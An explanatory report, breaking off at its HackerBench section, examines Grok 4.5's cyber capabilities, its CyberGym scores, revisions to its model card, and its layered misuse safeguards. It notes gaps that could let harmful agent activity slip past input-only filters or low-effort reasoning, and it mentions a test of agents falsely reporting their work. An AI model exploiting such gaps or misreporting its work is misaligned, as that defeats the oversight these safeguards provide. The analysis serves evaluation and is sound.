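# Grok 4.5: cybersecurity capabilities and safety disclosures at launch

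## The release of Grok 4.5 and what its makers published

Grok 4.5 is a large language model for programming, office work and other long tasks on a computer. SpaceXAI released it on 8 July 2026. The company, formerly xAI, is now the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX and treats its old and new names as interchangeable. It trained the model with Cursor, a start-up whose code editor lets programmers hand work to language models. The two had been partners since April, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, and SpaceX later took up an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The deal was due to close in the third quarter, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). Cursor was still a "soon-to-be subsidiary" at launch, according to Peers's *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, and the two companies announced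 the model in separate posts.

Those posts contained almost nothing about the model's ability to hack or the safeguards against misuse. The first figures came in a document dated six days later. Hacking ability is a concern for this coding model because its makers aimed to teach it much the same habits that people need to find security holes in unfamiliar code. Cursor supplied trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read) from its records of how programmers and coding agents work. The companies also used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training rewards success. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of such tasks, chiefly multi-step software engineering, and says some attempts could run for hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes the aim as a model that investigates problems, uses tools, recovers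 from mistakes and checks the outcome.

### Vulnerabilities, agents and safeguards

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the input or code that uses it. Suppose an image viewer writes past the end of its memory whenever a file's header gives the wrong length. That flaw is the vulnerability, and the exploit is a file that an attacker has built to trigger it and take over the machine.

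Defenders build exploits too. A maintainer who receives a bug report will usually want to reproduce the crash before writing a patch, then run the same input again to check that the patch works. A request for help with this is dual-use, meaning the answer would help both defenders and attackers. It is often impossible to tell from the wording which of them is asking, and most disagreements about how strict a model should be stem from this uncertainty.

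Language models do such work as agents, which repeatedly issue a command, read the result and decide on the next step. The software that gives a model tools and runs it through a test is called the harness, and it affects the model's scores. SpaceXAI's launch post gives results from two versions of DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. On DeepSWE 1.0, each company's model ran in that company's own harness, and Grok 4.5 scored 62% while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 56%. On DeepSWE 1.1, the test's maker ran all the models in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, and Grok 4.5 scored 53% while Opus 4.8 scored 59%. The harness may not explain the whole reversal, because the test version also changed, but comparisons between scores from different set-ups call for caution.

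Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, give it standing instructions in a system prompt, filter what users send and close the accounts of people who break the rules. To measure ability alone, testers have to switch these safeguards off, since a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for inability. The result is called an unrestricted score. To test the safeguards themselves, testers measure two rates. The harmful compliance rate is the share of requests the model should refuse but carries out, and the benign refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests it refuses. Lower is better for both, but they need to be read together because a useless model that refused every request would still have a perfect harmful compliance rate.

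SpaceXAI eventually reported results from two cyber tests. CyberGym is a public benchmark in which an agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, while HackerBench is an internal set of hacking tasks that SpaceXAI has not published. Both appear in the company's model card (some companies call this a system card), a public document that describes a model's abilities, tests, limits and safeguards. Model cards began as a custom, but a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has affected them since it came into force on 1 January 2026.

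### Why hacking ability was a public issue by July 2026

By the time Grok 4.5 came out, language models were already known to be able to find serious security flaws. In February Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 zero-days, or previously unknown vulnerabilities, in open-source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), a member of Anthropic's team or an outside security researcher validated each one. Attackers could use some of the flaws to crash a system and others to corrupt its memory. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, called the situation "a race between defenders and attackers".

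Finding flaws faster does not automatically favour the defenders in that race, because attackers can independently find and exploit flaws that defenders have found but not yet patched. In its account of Daybreak, a security programme, OpenAI said that finding vulnerabilities used to be the bottleneck and that defenders now have more of them than they can handle. Its response included an effort to help widely used open-source projects fix the flaws found in them, and more than 30 projects committed to take part, including Python and the download tool cURL. The gap between finding and fixing flaws matters for Grok 4.5 because SpaceXAI later argued that its model's abilities mainly help defenders.

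The law firm Cravath's monthly digest, *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), described regulators and businesses in June as still preparing for models' growing cyber abilities. The US government temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* attributes the decision to security risks raised by "unspecified national security officials", but gives no dates, names no agency and does not describe the risks. It accompanies a podcast episode of 5 August, so the restrictions were imposed and lifted before then. SpaceXAI had already published Fable 5's scores beside its own on 8 July.

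Something similar happened with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to release in June. Yicai's *SpaceX联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, attributed the delay to a request from the US government, which feared misuse that would threaten national security. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the Trump administration had asked for a limited release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, a day after Grok 4.5 came out. Axios mentioned no comparable request to SpaceXAI.

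The developers responded by giving users different levels of access based on trust. OpenAI's pilot scheme, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, gives people stronger cyber capabilities based on their identity, and the company set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work. Anthropic runs a comparable scheme, and Cursor's customers can apply to it. Cursor's help page *Cyber Safeguards* says that Anthropic's safeguards on its recent Opus models can limit some legitimate security tasks. Organisations that Anthropic approves may use the models without those safeguards, but they lose Cursor's usual guarantee that nobody retains their data. The page covers only Anthropic's models and does not mention Grok 4.5.

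Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, thought developers were fighting "a losing battle" because some would add guardrails and others would not, but he thought it was still worth fighting. IBM cited GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as a powerful model without guardrails. Anyone can download its weights.

### The posts of 8 July

SpaceXAI's announcement is a fairly detailed sales document. The company presented Grok 4.5 as its strongest model, reported scores on several software engineering tests, and showed small applications that the model had built from one prompt each. It priced the model at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Anthropic was charging $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5 also used fewer tokens, averaging about 16,000 per task on the SWE-Bench Pro coding test, compared with about 67,000 for Opus 4.8. Musk described it on X as "an Opus-class model,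 but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost".

The post does not discuss cyber risk or any other safety topic. The closest it comes to security is a score of 83.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026), published a few days later, describes the set as including some "security-style workflows". The low price also bears on misuse, although SpaceXAI presented it purely as a commercial advantage. Finding vulnerabilities largely depends on making many attempts, and a cheaper agent allows more attempts for the same money.

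Cursor's post has one sentence on cybersecurity: "We've also added new safeguards reflecting the model's cybersecurity capabilities." It comes at the end of a paragraph about subscription plans, right after an announcement that customers would get double usage in the first week. Cursor did not describe the safeguards or the capabilities, and did not mention any test of either. The sentence also leaves unclear whether the safeguards applied only inside Cursor's editor or also to programmers who reached the model through SpaceXAI's own interface.

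Still, the sentence suggests that somebody at Cursor or SpaceXAI had formed a view of the model's hacking ability before launch, because a company has no reason to add safeguards that reflect a capability unless it thinks the model has that capability. Cursor was more forthcoming about its in-house benchmark. In a footnote nearly five times as long as everything about cybersecurity in the same post, it disclosed that an old copy of its own code had accidentally been included in the training data, that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on the benchmark, and that it could not tell how large the advantage was.

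Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, the announcement on its user forum, reproduces much of the post but omits its one sentence on safeguards. An early version of Cursor's product page, *Grok 4.5*, also omits that sentence, though it keeps the neighbouring one about double usage.

Outsiders noticed how little information SpaceXAI had published about Grok 4.5. Latent Space's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, first Opus-class model post Cursor acquisition* (2026) relayed the few facts about training and data, then remarked that "this is all the information we have". Osmani, an engineer who liked the model's coding, wrote that he would like to see its safeguards and governance published, and that safety and trust were where he most wanted it to mature.

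### What the press made of one sentence

Several trade outlets took their facts from Bloomberg's coverage of the launch. The Next Web's *Musk’s SpaceXAI ships ‘Opus-class’ Grok 4.5 to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic* relays Bloomberg's report that the new model went beyond Cursor's earlier ones by targeting legal and financial work and by adding cybersecurity features. "Features" could mean tools for security teams or restraints on attackers. The second meaning is more likely, since Cursor's post offers no security tools.

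Other outlets resolved the ambiguity incorrectly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceXAI Challenges OpenAI and Anthropic With Enterprise-Focused Grok 4.5* included cybersecurity among the jobs that Cursor said the model was designed for, but Cursor's own list consists of software engineering, data science, finance and legal work. In *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model*, So (2026) wrote that the companies had built in safeguards "to enhance" the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Cursor had written that the capabilities were the reason for the safeguards.

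Press coverage included a much more informative statement of policy than the sentence in the launch post. The Next Web quoted Cursor as having taken steps to "detect and block bad actors" while preserving legitimate security research, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East paraphrased the statement as counting vulnerability discovery and software testing as legitimate. Trade coverage also reported that Cursor had decided not to move users to a weaker model without telling them. As described, the policy is to stop particular people and particular kinds of work while leaving the model at full strength for everyone else.

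The quoted phrase does not appear in Cursor's launch post, its forum announcement or the early product page. It may come from another version of the post or from something Cursor sent to reporters. SpaceXAI made a similar claim about weaker models in the model card of 14 July, where it wrote, "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models," so it is reasonable to treat that part of the statement as the companies' real position. The part about detecting bad actors comes from the press reports, none of which explains how the detection works.

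### The model card of 14 July and its revision

The card is 22 pages long and gives less than two of them to cybersecurity. It is dated six days after the model went on sale. SpaceXAI sold access through its API and made Grok 4.5 the default model in Grok Build, its command-line coding agent, and in its add-ins for Word, PowerPoint and Excel. Cursor offered the model on every plan, and OpenRouter, Vercel, Cloudflare, Snowflake and Databricks also offered it to their customers. SpaceXAI planned to bring it to its consumer apps and to X "at a later date". It withheld the model from the European Union at launch and expected to start selling it there in mid-July. Programmers outside the EU, who are among the people best placed to use a model for offensive or defensive security work, had access from the first day.

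SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5's cybersecurity-relevant capabilities as "enhanced" but did not name the model or level it was comparing them with. It said the version on sale refuses "the large majority of clearly harmful cyber requests", and that it therefore reported ability and safeguards as separate numbers, using CyberGym for ability and HackerBench for safeguards. It judged the capability "most useful to defenders" for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, rather than for carrying out an attack from beginning to end.

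Little evidence supports that last judgement. The card contains no tests of finding unknown vulnerabilities, patching them or carrying out a complete attack. CyberGym covers known flaws, and SpaceXAI itself introduced it as a measure of "offensive security capability". The general coding scores lend the claim some indirect support, since a model that repairs ordinary bugs well can probably repair many security bugs too. But the claim depends on a comparison with attackers, and these scores are no evidence that the model is weak at attack.

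SpaceXAI also said it does not restrict the model "in any legitimate use case", and it called its safeguards "high-precision and non-intrusive". The company named hardening critical infrastructure among the uses it wanted to protect. Together with the sentence about never falling back to other models, this looks like a criticism of competitors whose safeguards get in the way of security professionals. Cursor's help page on Anthropic's models partly supports that complaint. How much the promise means depends on who decides which uses are legitimate, and honest people will disagree about dual-use requests.

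SpaceXAI published a revision of its *Model Card* (2026) on 20 July, with the new date beneath the original on the cover. It kept the wording of the general claims about cyber ability but changed the comparison with rival models on CyberGym and rewrote the description of HackerBench. The new description includes some "borderline, and dual-use requests" among those the model should refuse, which is in tension with the promise not to interfere with any legitimate use. The company also added "with fallback" to most of Fable 5's scores, presumably because another model answers some requests that Fable 5 does not.

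The revision suggests that SpaceXAI assembled the first version hurriedly. It lowers Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, from 65.5% to 54.8%. It also reassigns a DeepSWE score of 44% from the older Grok 4.3 to GLM-5.2, the model that SpaceXAI's launch post had already credited with it. The revision also seems to introduce a new error. In the first version, Grok 4.5 scored 85.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% on DeepSearchQA, a test of answering questions by searching. The revision changes these scores to 38.4% and 40.7%, which are identical to the two models' scores on RelBench, an unrelated test of prediction from databases on the previous page.

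## CyberGym: SpaceXAI's test of the model's ability to exploit known flaws

Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on CyberGym with its safeguards switched off. SpaceXAI published no other test devoted to how well the model can hack, as opposed to how often it refuses to. Interpreting the company's evidence of ability therefore requires knowing what CyberGym tests and how other models scored. SpaceXAI substantially changed its comparison with other models between the two versions of its model card, and at least one rival's score still looks wrong.

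### What the agent has to do

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) at UC Berkeley built CyberGym from 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, including cURL, OpenSSL and the video tool FFmpeg. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds random inputs to open-source programs and reports any inputs that trigger a fault. Developers had patched every flaw at least three months before it entered the benchmark.

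For each task, the agent receives the program's source code from before the patch, a runnable copy of the program, and a short description of the flaw. The median description is 24 words long and gives the flaw's rough location, type and cause. The median codebase has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines. The agent must produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. It can submit an attempt, see how the program reacts and try again.

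In one of the paper's examples, the description named a function that reads a certain kind of image file and said the flaw appears when one block of the file is too short. An agent running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, searched the code for the function and worked out the block's layout. It then found a sample image in the project's test files and made a malformed version of it. The first attempt had no effect, but after the agent added one byte, the program read past the end of its memory.

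A program checks the answers, so no human or model has to judge them. The testers compile each project with sanitizers, which are built-in checks that stop the program and report an error when it misuses memory. A successful input must cause such a crash in the old version but not in the patched one. An input that crashes both has probably hit a different bug. The score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent meets both conditions.

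Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that human experts need around five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. When they tested eleven models themselves, the highest success rate was 22.0%. If SpaceXAI ran the whole benchmark, Grok 4.5 reproduced about 1,210 of the flaws.

### Crashes and working exploits

SpaceXAI described CyberGym as a test of "reproducing crashes and assembling working exploits for known vulnerabilities". This is accurate about reproducing crashes but imprecise at best about working exploits, because the agent passes as soon as the program crashes in the right way.

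People normally use "working exploit" for something that takes control of a machine or steals data from it, though the term could cover any input that triggers a flaw, which may be all an attacker needs to knock a service offline. A sanitizer crash is weaker evidence of a working exploit than even an ordinary crash, because the sanitizer stops the program at the first illegal memory access, and the same input might have no visible effect on the version people use. Wang and colleagues listed exploitation and patching as future work.

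A separate benchmark, ExploitGym, begins roughly where CyberGym ends. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code on the target. The benchmark has 869 challenges and gives no credit for partial progress.

The difference between the two skills can be very large. *Claude Opus 4.8 Tops The Intelligence Index Yet Mythos Dominates Hacking*, a news report on Anthropic's internal tests, says that the company's restricted Mythos model produced working exploits for 70.8% of the Firefox targets, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On CyberGym, the two models are only five points apart. Mythos scored 83.1% in April, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, according to SpaceXAI's revised card. Grok 4.5's score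 falls between the two, so it gives almost no indication of how well the model can write working exploits.

### The zero for Opus 4.8

In the card of 14 July, SpaceXAI reported scores of 80.4% for Grok 4.5, 73.7% for GPT-5.5 and 0.0% for Opus 4.8. According to a footnote, Opus 4.8 scored zero because it, like other Anthropic models, refused to reproduce any vulnerabilities.

The zero therefore measured Anthropic's safeguards, and a model that could not program at all would have received the same score. SpaceXAI had switched off Grok 4.5's safeguards, explaining in the same section that CyberGym is "a capability probe rather than a refusal test". That reasoning also applies to Opus 4.8. If safeguards obscure ability, testers need to remove them from every model or leave out the affected models.

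The refusals are worth reporting, but they belong with the refusal rates from HackerBench because they concern access. A programmer with only ordinary access to Opus 4.8 may get no help reproducing a bug, and SpaceXAI was selling a model that it said would not get in the way of such work. A reader interested in risk would draw the wrong conclusion from Opus 4.8's zero, because an organisation that Anthropic has approved can use Opus 4.8 without the safeguards behind these refusals, and an attacker might find a way around them.

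SpaceXAI corrected this on 20 July. The revised card lists Opus 4.8 at 78.1% and adds Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Grok 4.5's score stayed the same, but it dropped from first place to third. SpaceXAI could have included GPT-5.6 Sol in the first version, since it had already tested the model on AI research tasks for that version.

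| Model | Card of 14 July | Revision of 20 July | Gap from Grok 4.5 in the revision | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | not listed | 83.8% | +3.4 points | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not listed | 83.6% | +3.2 points | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4% | 80.4% | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 78.1% | −2.3 points | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 73.7% | −6.7 points | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | not listed | 73.1% | −7.3 points | 1.5 |

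### Where the rivals' figures come from

SpaceXAI wrote in the revision that it took the other models' results from their developers' system cards, using results measured without safeguards where it could. It cites five cards, but readers can't find the numbers for OpenAI's models by following the citations.

The clearest problem with SpaceXAI's comparison is its score for GPT-5.5, which is 8.1 points lower than the 81.8% OpenAI published in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). OpenAI's figure is 1.4 points higher than Grok 4.5's score, so Grok 4.5 would come fourth if the comparison used it. The cybersecurity section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers hacking competitions, web vulnerabilities, simulated networks and long searches for new flaws, but has no CyberGym result.

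The 73.7% does not come from the source that SpaceXAI named, and is probably left over from the first card. The footnote about refusals implies that somebody ran Anthropic's models with their safeguards on, and SpaceXAI may have tested GPT-5.5 in the same way. OpenAI introduced stricter filters for cyber requests with GPT-5.5 and warned that some users might find them annoying. If those filters blocked some of the tasks, GPT-5.5 would have lost points for the same reason that Opus 4.8 lost all of them, though the effect would have been harder to notice. This is a guess, because a different harness could also have caused the shortfall.

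GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.6% has a similar problem, because the six cyber benchmarks in OpenAI's system card for that model don't include CyberGym. The number may well be right, since OpenAI published GPT-5.5's CyberGym score in a launch post rather than a system card.

The Anthropic figures look better supported. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 also reports 73.1% for Opus 4.7, and Machine Heart's *How GPT-5.5-Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports the same 83.8% for Mythos 5. SpaceXAI attributes the 78.1% for Opus 4.8 to that model's *System Card* (2026), which Anthropic published on 28 May, nearly seven weeks before SpaceXAI published the zero.

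### How much the gaps mean

CyberGym's 1,507 flaws are a sample of those its makers might have collected, so even a perfectly run test would have given a slightly higher or lower score on a different sample. The standard error is the usual measure of how much this chance selection typically shifts a score. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Grok 4.5's score of 80.4% gives √(0.804 × 0.196 / 1,507), or about 0.010, which is one percentage point. A conventional 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 78.4% to 82.4%.

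Every gap between Grok 4.5 and a rival in the revised card is bigger than one point, but a gap needs to be nearly three points wide before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. This is because both models' scores have errors, which combine to give the gap an error of about 1.4 or 1.5 points. By that standard, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are ahead of Grok 4.5, though not by much, and Opus 4.7 is clearly behind. Grok 4.5's 2.3-point lead over Opus 4.8 and its 1.4-point deficit against GPT-5.5, based on OpenAI's figure, are too small to settle which model is better.

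This calculation treats the scores as independent, but all the models face the same flaws. If they tend to fail on the same ones, smaller gaps become meaningful. Checking this would require task-by-task results, which the card does not include.

It also assumes that SpaceXAI ran all 1,507 tasks, although the company did not say how many it ran. Wang and colleagues offer a random subset of 300 tasks for people with smaller budgets. On that subset, the standard error of Grok 4.5's score would be 2.3 points, and its deficits against Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

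### Differences in how companies run the test

Differences in test setup are probably a bigger problem than sampling error. Companies choose their own harness, limits on time and money, and how long the model may reason, and these choices can change a score by much more than three points. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. They also ran GPT-4.1 in four different harnesses, which all did about equally well but solved different tasks. Counting a task as solved if any of the four succeeded gave 18.4%, almost twice the best single result. A company that allowed several attempts and kept the best one would get a similar boost.

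Behaviour that has little to do with skill can also affect scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored poorly in the original tests partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation.

SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.5 at its "high" effort setting. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", in a research environment that it said could give slightly different output from the public product. SpaceXAI labelled the Anthropic Opus models it listed as "max". These settings have no common scale. SpaceXAI specified the harness for several of its coding tests, but for CyberGym it specified neither the harness nor the budget. It labelled the score "Mean Reproduced", which suggests an average over several runs, but it did not say how many.

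Other developers' comparisons have the same weakness. In an older post on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic singled out the results it got under the public leaderboard's cost limits, which suggests that budgets affect scores. *Feyospace-v1* (September 2026), a paper on training models for security work, tests open models on CyberGym in one shared harness but uses developers' own figures for closed models.

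A model might also solve a task from memory if it saw the flaw, its patch or even a working input during training. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after the end of its training data, and found no significant difference for the four models they could check. Nobody can repeat that check on Grok 4.5, because its pretraining data runs to January 2026 and the newest flaw in the benchmark dates from April 2025. The earlier result is mildly reassuring, but it concerns much weaker models that solved few of the tasks.

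### Other changes in the revised card

The CyberGym score comes from SpaceXAI's account of its own test, so how carefully the company reports other numbers is relevant. The revision fixed several errors but raised new doubts.

The strangest change is still that two DeepSearchQA scores now match those on RelBench. The RelBench scores are the same in both versions of the card, while the two DeepSearchQA scores each changed by more than 40 points. SpaceXAI added a footnote saying that it had used its own implementation of the test, which might explain why scores changed but not why two of them match an unrelated benchmark to the decimal. Somebody almost certainly pasted in the wrong numbers. GPT-5.5, which had the best score in the first version at 87.8%, is no longer in the comparison.

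A less conspicuous change, to the description of the WMDP test, bears more directly on CyberGym. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry. In the first card, SpaceXAI said it had run WMDP with the release safeguards on. In the revision, it said it had run all the tests in the section without safeguards unless otherwise stated, and it noted no exception for WMDP. The scores are the same in both, at 90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry. Perhaps the safeguards make no difference to multiple-choice questions. Otherwise one description of the test conditions is wrong, and the claim that the 80.4% CyberGym score is unrestricted could be wrong too.

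Most of the remaining changes are small. Opus 4.8's score on DeepSWE 1.1 fell from 59.8% to 59.0%, and GLM-5.2's score on a test of questions about codebases rose from 72% to 74%. Several effort labels changed without any change to the scores beside them. SpaceXAI also removed GPT-5.5's score of 65% from FalseClaimBench, its internal test of whether agents report their work truthfully.

The changes do not consistently favour Grok 4.5. On a test of banking tasks, the addition of GPT-5.6 Sol moved Grok 4.5 from first place to second. Only two of Grok 4.5's own printed scores changed, those for DeepSearchQA and for a test of office work, on which it lost four points out of more than 1,500. The 80.4% score stayed the same, but the card does not indicate that anyone ran the test again.

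### The best scores on CyberGym

Grok 4.5's score was close to the best among general-purpose models in July, but specialised systems had already scored higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reached 85.6%, according to Machine Heart. OpenAI reserves that model for vetted defenders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. depthfirst wrote that multiple companies were claiming more than 90%, but did not name them.

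Scores in that range are hard to interpret because some of the remaining failures are caused by faults in the benchmark. depthfirst found cases where the description, the patch and the reference answer did not agree, and others where the agent had triggered a different bug. Wang and colleagues had also found that some of the inputs that crashed patched programs exposed previously unreported flaws, but an agent that finds a new flaw instead of the requested one still fails the task. They also checked 300 of the descriptions by hand and judged 96% of them good enough. If that rate holds throughout, around 60 tasks have inadequate descriptions. They account for four percentage points of the score, which is more than the gap between Grok 4.5 and Mythos 5.

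depthfirst concluded that the industry should stop using the standard version of CyberGym as its main measure of cyber ability. The company builds security products and has an internal benchmark of its own, so it has some interest in saying so, but the argument is sound. SpaceXAI still has a CyberGym section in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, for a later model.

### What the test leaves out

CyberGym has four difficulty levels. At Level 1, the standard one, the agent gets a description of the flaw along with the code. Level 0 can test the discovery of unknown flaws because the agent gets only the code. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% without it. SpaceXAI did not state which level it used, but it wrote of "known vulnerabilities" and compared its score with results from other developers, who mostly publish Level 1 scores.

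The score is still some evidence of the model's ability to find new flaws. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 431 projects without giving them descriptions of any flaws, and confirmed 7 new vulnerabilities found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5. GPT-5 was also better at reproducing known flaws, so they called CyberGym a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models are limited evidence for that conclusion, but the two skills plausibly go together, since both require tracing how an input travels through a large program. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle of the AI Security Market*, based on outside tests, also rates the model's offensive performance as near the frontier.

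CyberGym also covers a narrow range of flaws. Its tasks involve memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, because sanitizers can detect these errors automatically. Memory errors are common and dangerous, but CyberGym has no tasks involving other kinds of flaws, such as one that lets a website customer read another's invoices.

CyberGym also doesn't involve attacking a network, where an intruder has to move between machines, steal passwords and avoid detection. Models can improve at this much faster than their CyberGym scores suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol's CyberGym score in SpaceXAI's card is less than two points above the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5. But in UK AI Security Institute tests described in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the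 difference is large.

CyberGym also has no human participants, so it cannot measure how much a model helps a beginner. This matters for misuse because a model that only matches experts helps novices more than it helps experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card includes an outside assessment by the security company Irregular, which judged that the model significantly helped novice and moderately skilled operators find and exploit vulnerabilities.

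Finally, the agent never has to repair anything. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark from the same Berkeley group that had appeared in June, covers the whole process from discovering a flaw to patching it. According to depthfirst, it has 920 tasks from 139 projects. It shares some of the original's limits on programming languages and types of bug, but a score on it would have been much better evidence than a count of crashes for SpaceXAI's claim that the model mainly helps defenders.

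## The safeguards and SpaceXAI's tests of them

SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.5 with safeguards, so customers get a different version from the one that scored 80.4% on CyberGym. SpaceXAI claims that the version it sells refuses "the large majority of clearly harmful cyber requests". The main evidence for this claim is HackerBench, a test that SpaceXAI designed and ran itself. Grok 4.5 beat both rivals on the test, but SpaceXAI published so little about it that the result is hard to interpret.

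### The layers

SpaceXAI describes several layers of safeguards, the most basic of which is training. The company fine-tunes the model on example answers, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to refuse requests from people who clearly intend to do serious harm or commit a crime. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company trained Grok 4.20, a model from April, on examples in which the model reasons about the refusal policy, then on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests to improve its judgment of which to refuse. Grok 4.5's training was probably similar, since SpaceXAI describes the same two stages.

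Many cybersecurity requests are dual-use, so it is often hard to tell whether the user intends harm. A model that refused only when that intent was clear would help attackers as well as defenders.

The system prompt is the next layer. SpaceXAI says its system prompts steer the model towards honesty and away from refusing harmless or hypothetical questions, so they are partly meant to make the model more permissive. The prompts also place special emphasis on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SpaceXAI mentions no equivalent instruction about hacking.

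Finally, SpaceXAI filters requests while the model is in use. It lists filters for child sexual abuse material, self-harm, and biological and chemical weapons, "alongside cyber-specific input safety controls", but does not explain what the cyber controls look for or what happens when they find it. The word "input" suggests that they inspect what goes into the model rather than the commands the model issues. If so, they may miss an agent that starts from an innocent-looking request and does something harmful later.

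SpaceXAI wrote only that Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with these filters. This could mean that only some customers get them, or that SpaceXAI may add them later.

### Which customers get which layers

The refusal training is part of the model, so it applies wherever the model runs. The other layers could differ between SpaceXAI's API, Grok Build, Cursor and the gateways that resell access. SpaceXAI lists these channels in the card but does not say which safeguards apply to each. It says only that its general refusal results also apply to Grok Build.

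In the biology section of the card's first version, SpaceXAI mentioned a "cyber/bio-relevant input decider", presumably a program that classifies requests, and said the same production safeguards applied in Grok Build as in other products where the model can use tools. SpaceXAI removed this passage six days later, perhaps only to tidy the biology section, but the edit deleted the card's only explicit statement that a cyber filter was running in Grok Build.

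Grok 4.5 probably did not have the additional filters everywhere it was deployed. In the card for the next model, Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI wrote that the model has them "on some deployment surfaces", which implies that it lacks them on others.

System prompts probably vary too. SpaceXAI's jailbreak tests included attacks placed in the system message, which suggests that some customers can write that message themselves. The company's earlier *Grok 4 Model Card* (xAI, 2025) gave separate refusal results for the API and the website, and discussed the effect of putting the refusal policy in the system prompt. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI gave a single set of results.

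In its launch post, Cursor writes that "we" added the new safeguards, which could mean Cursor or SpaceXAI, so it is unclear which safeguards Cursor users get. Cursor says that when Anthropic's models block a request inside Cursor, the block comes from Anthropic's API, not from Cursor. If Grok 4.5 works the same way, SpaceXAI's filters would cover every reseller that passes requests on to SpaceXAI's servers.

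Grok 4.5 has also become available through more channels. GitHub (2026) announced on 28 July that it was adding the model to its Copilot coding assistant, with a choice of low, medium or high reasoning effort. SpaceXAI reported refusal results for Grok 4.5 only at high effort. If the model learned to refuse by reasoning about a policy, as Grok 4.20 did, it might refuse less reliably at lower effort.

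### Enforcement and access for security professionals

Customers must follow SpaceXAI's acceptable use policy, but the card does not describe how the company finds or punishes people who break it. SpaceXAI promises "ongoing monitoring and patching" for jailbreaks that succeed, which is about fixing the model. The only mention of stopping particular people is a statement in the press that Cursor had taken steps to detect and block bad actors.

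OpenAI has published more than SpaceXAI about enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, software and human reviewers both take part, and they consider how severe the activity is and whether the user has done it before. OpenAI also tells developers that it may temporarily revoke access to its models if suspicious cyber activity in their traffic passes a threshold. SpaceXAI may have similar measures that it has not described.

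Security professionals have no published way to get Grok 4.5's refusals lifted. Cursor's page on access for security teams limits that access to three of Anthropic's Opus models, and Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes tiers of access for different kinds of security work. Some of SpaceXAI's customers may need a similar scheme, though the company could reply that it does not restrict legitimate uses. A penetration tester, who attacks clients' systems with their permission, could easily send one of the dual-use requests that the model is supposed to refuse in SpaceXAI's test.

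### HackerBench

HackerBench v0.2 is modelled on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. The tasks require a model to combine skills such as scouting a system, reasoning about its weaknesses and exploiting them. The benchmark includes both benign requests and requests that SpaceXAI thinks a model should refuse. SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.5 with its standard safeguards and the other models with the safeguards their developers supply.

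The Grok 4.6 card repeats the July results and adds two newer models.

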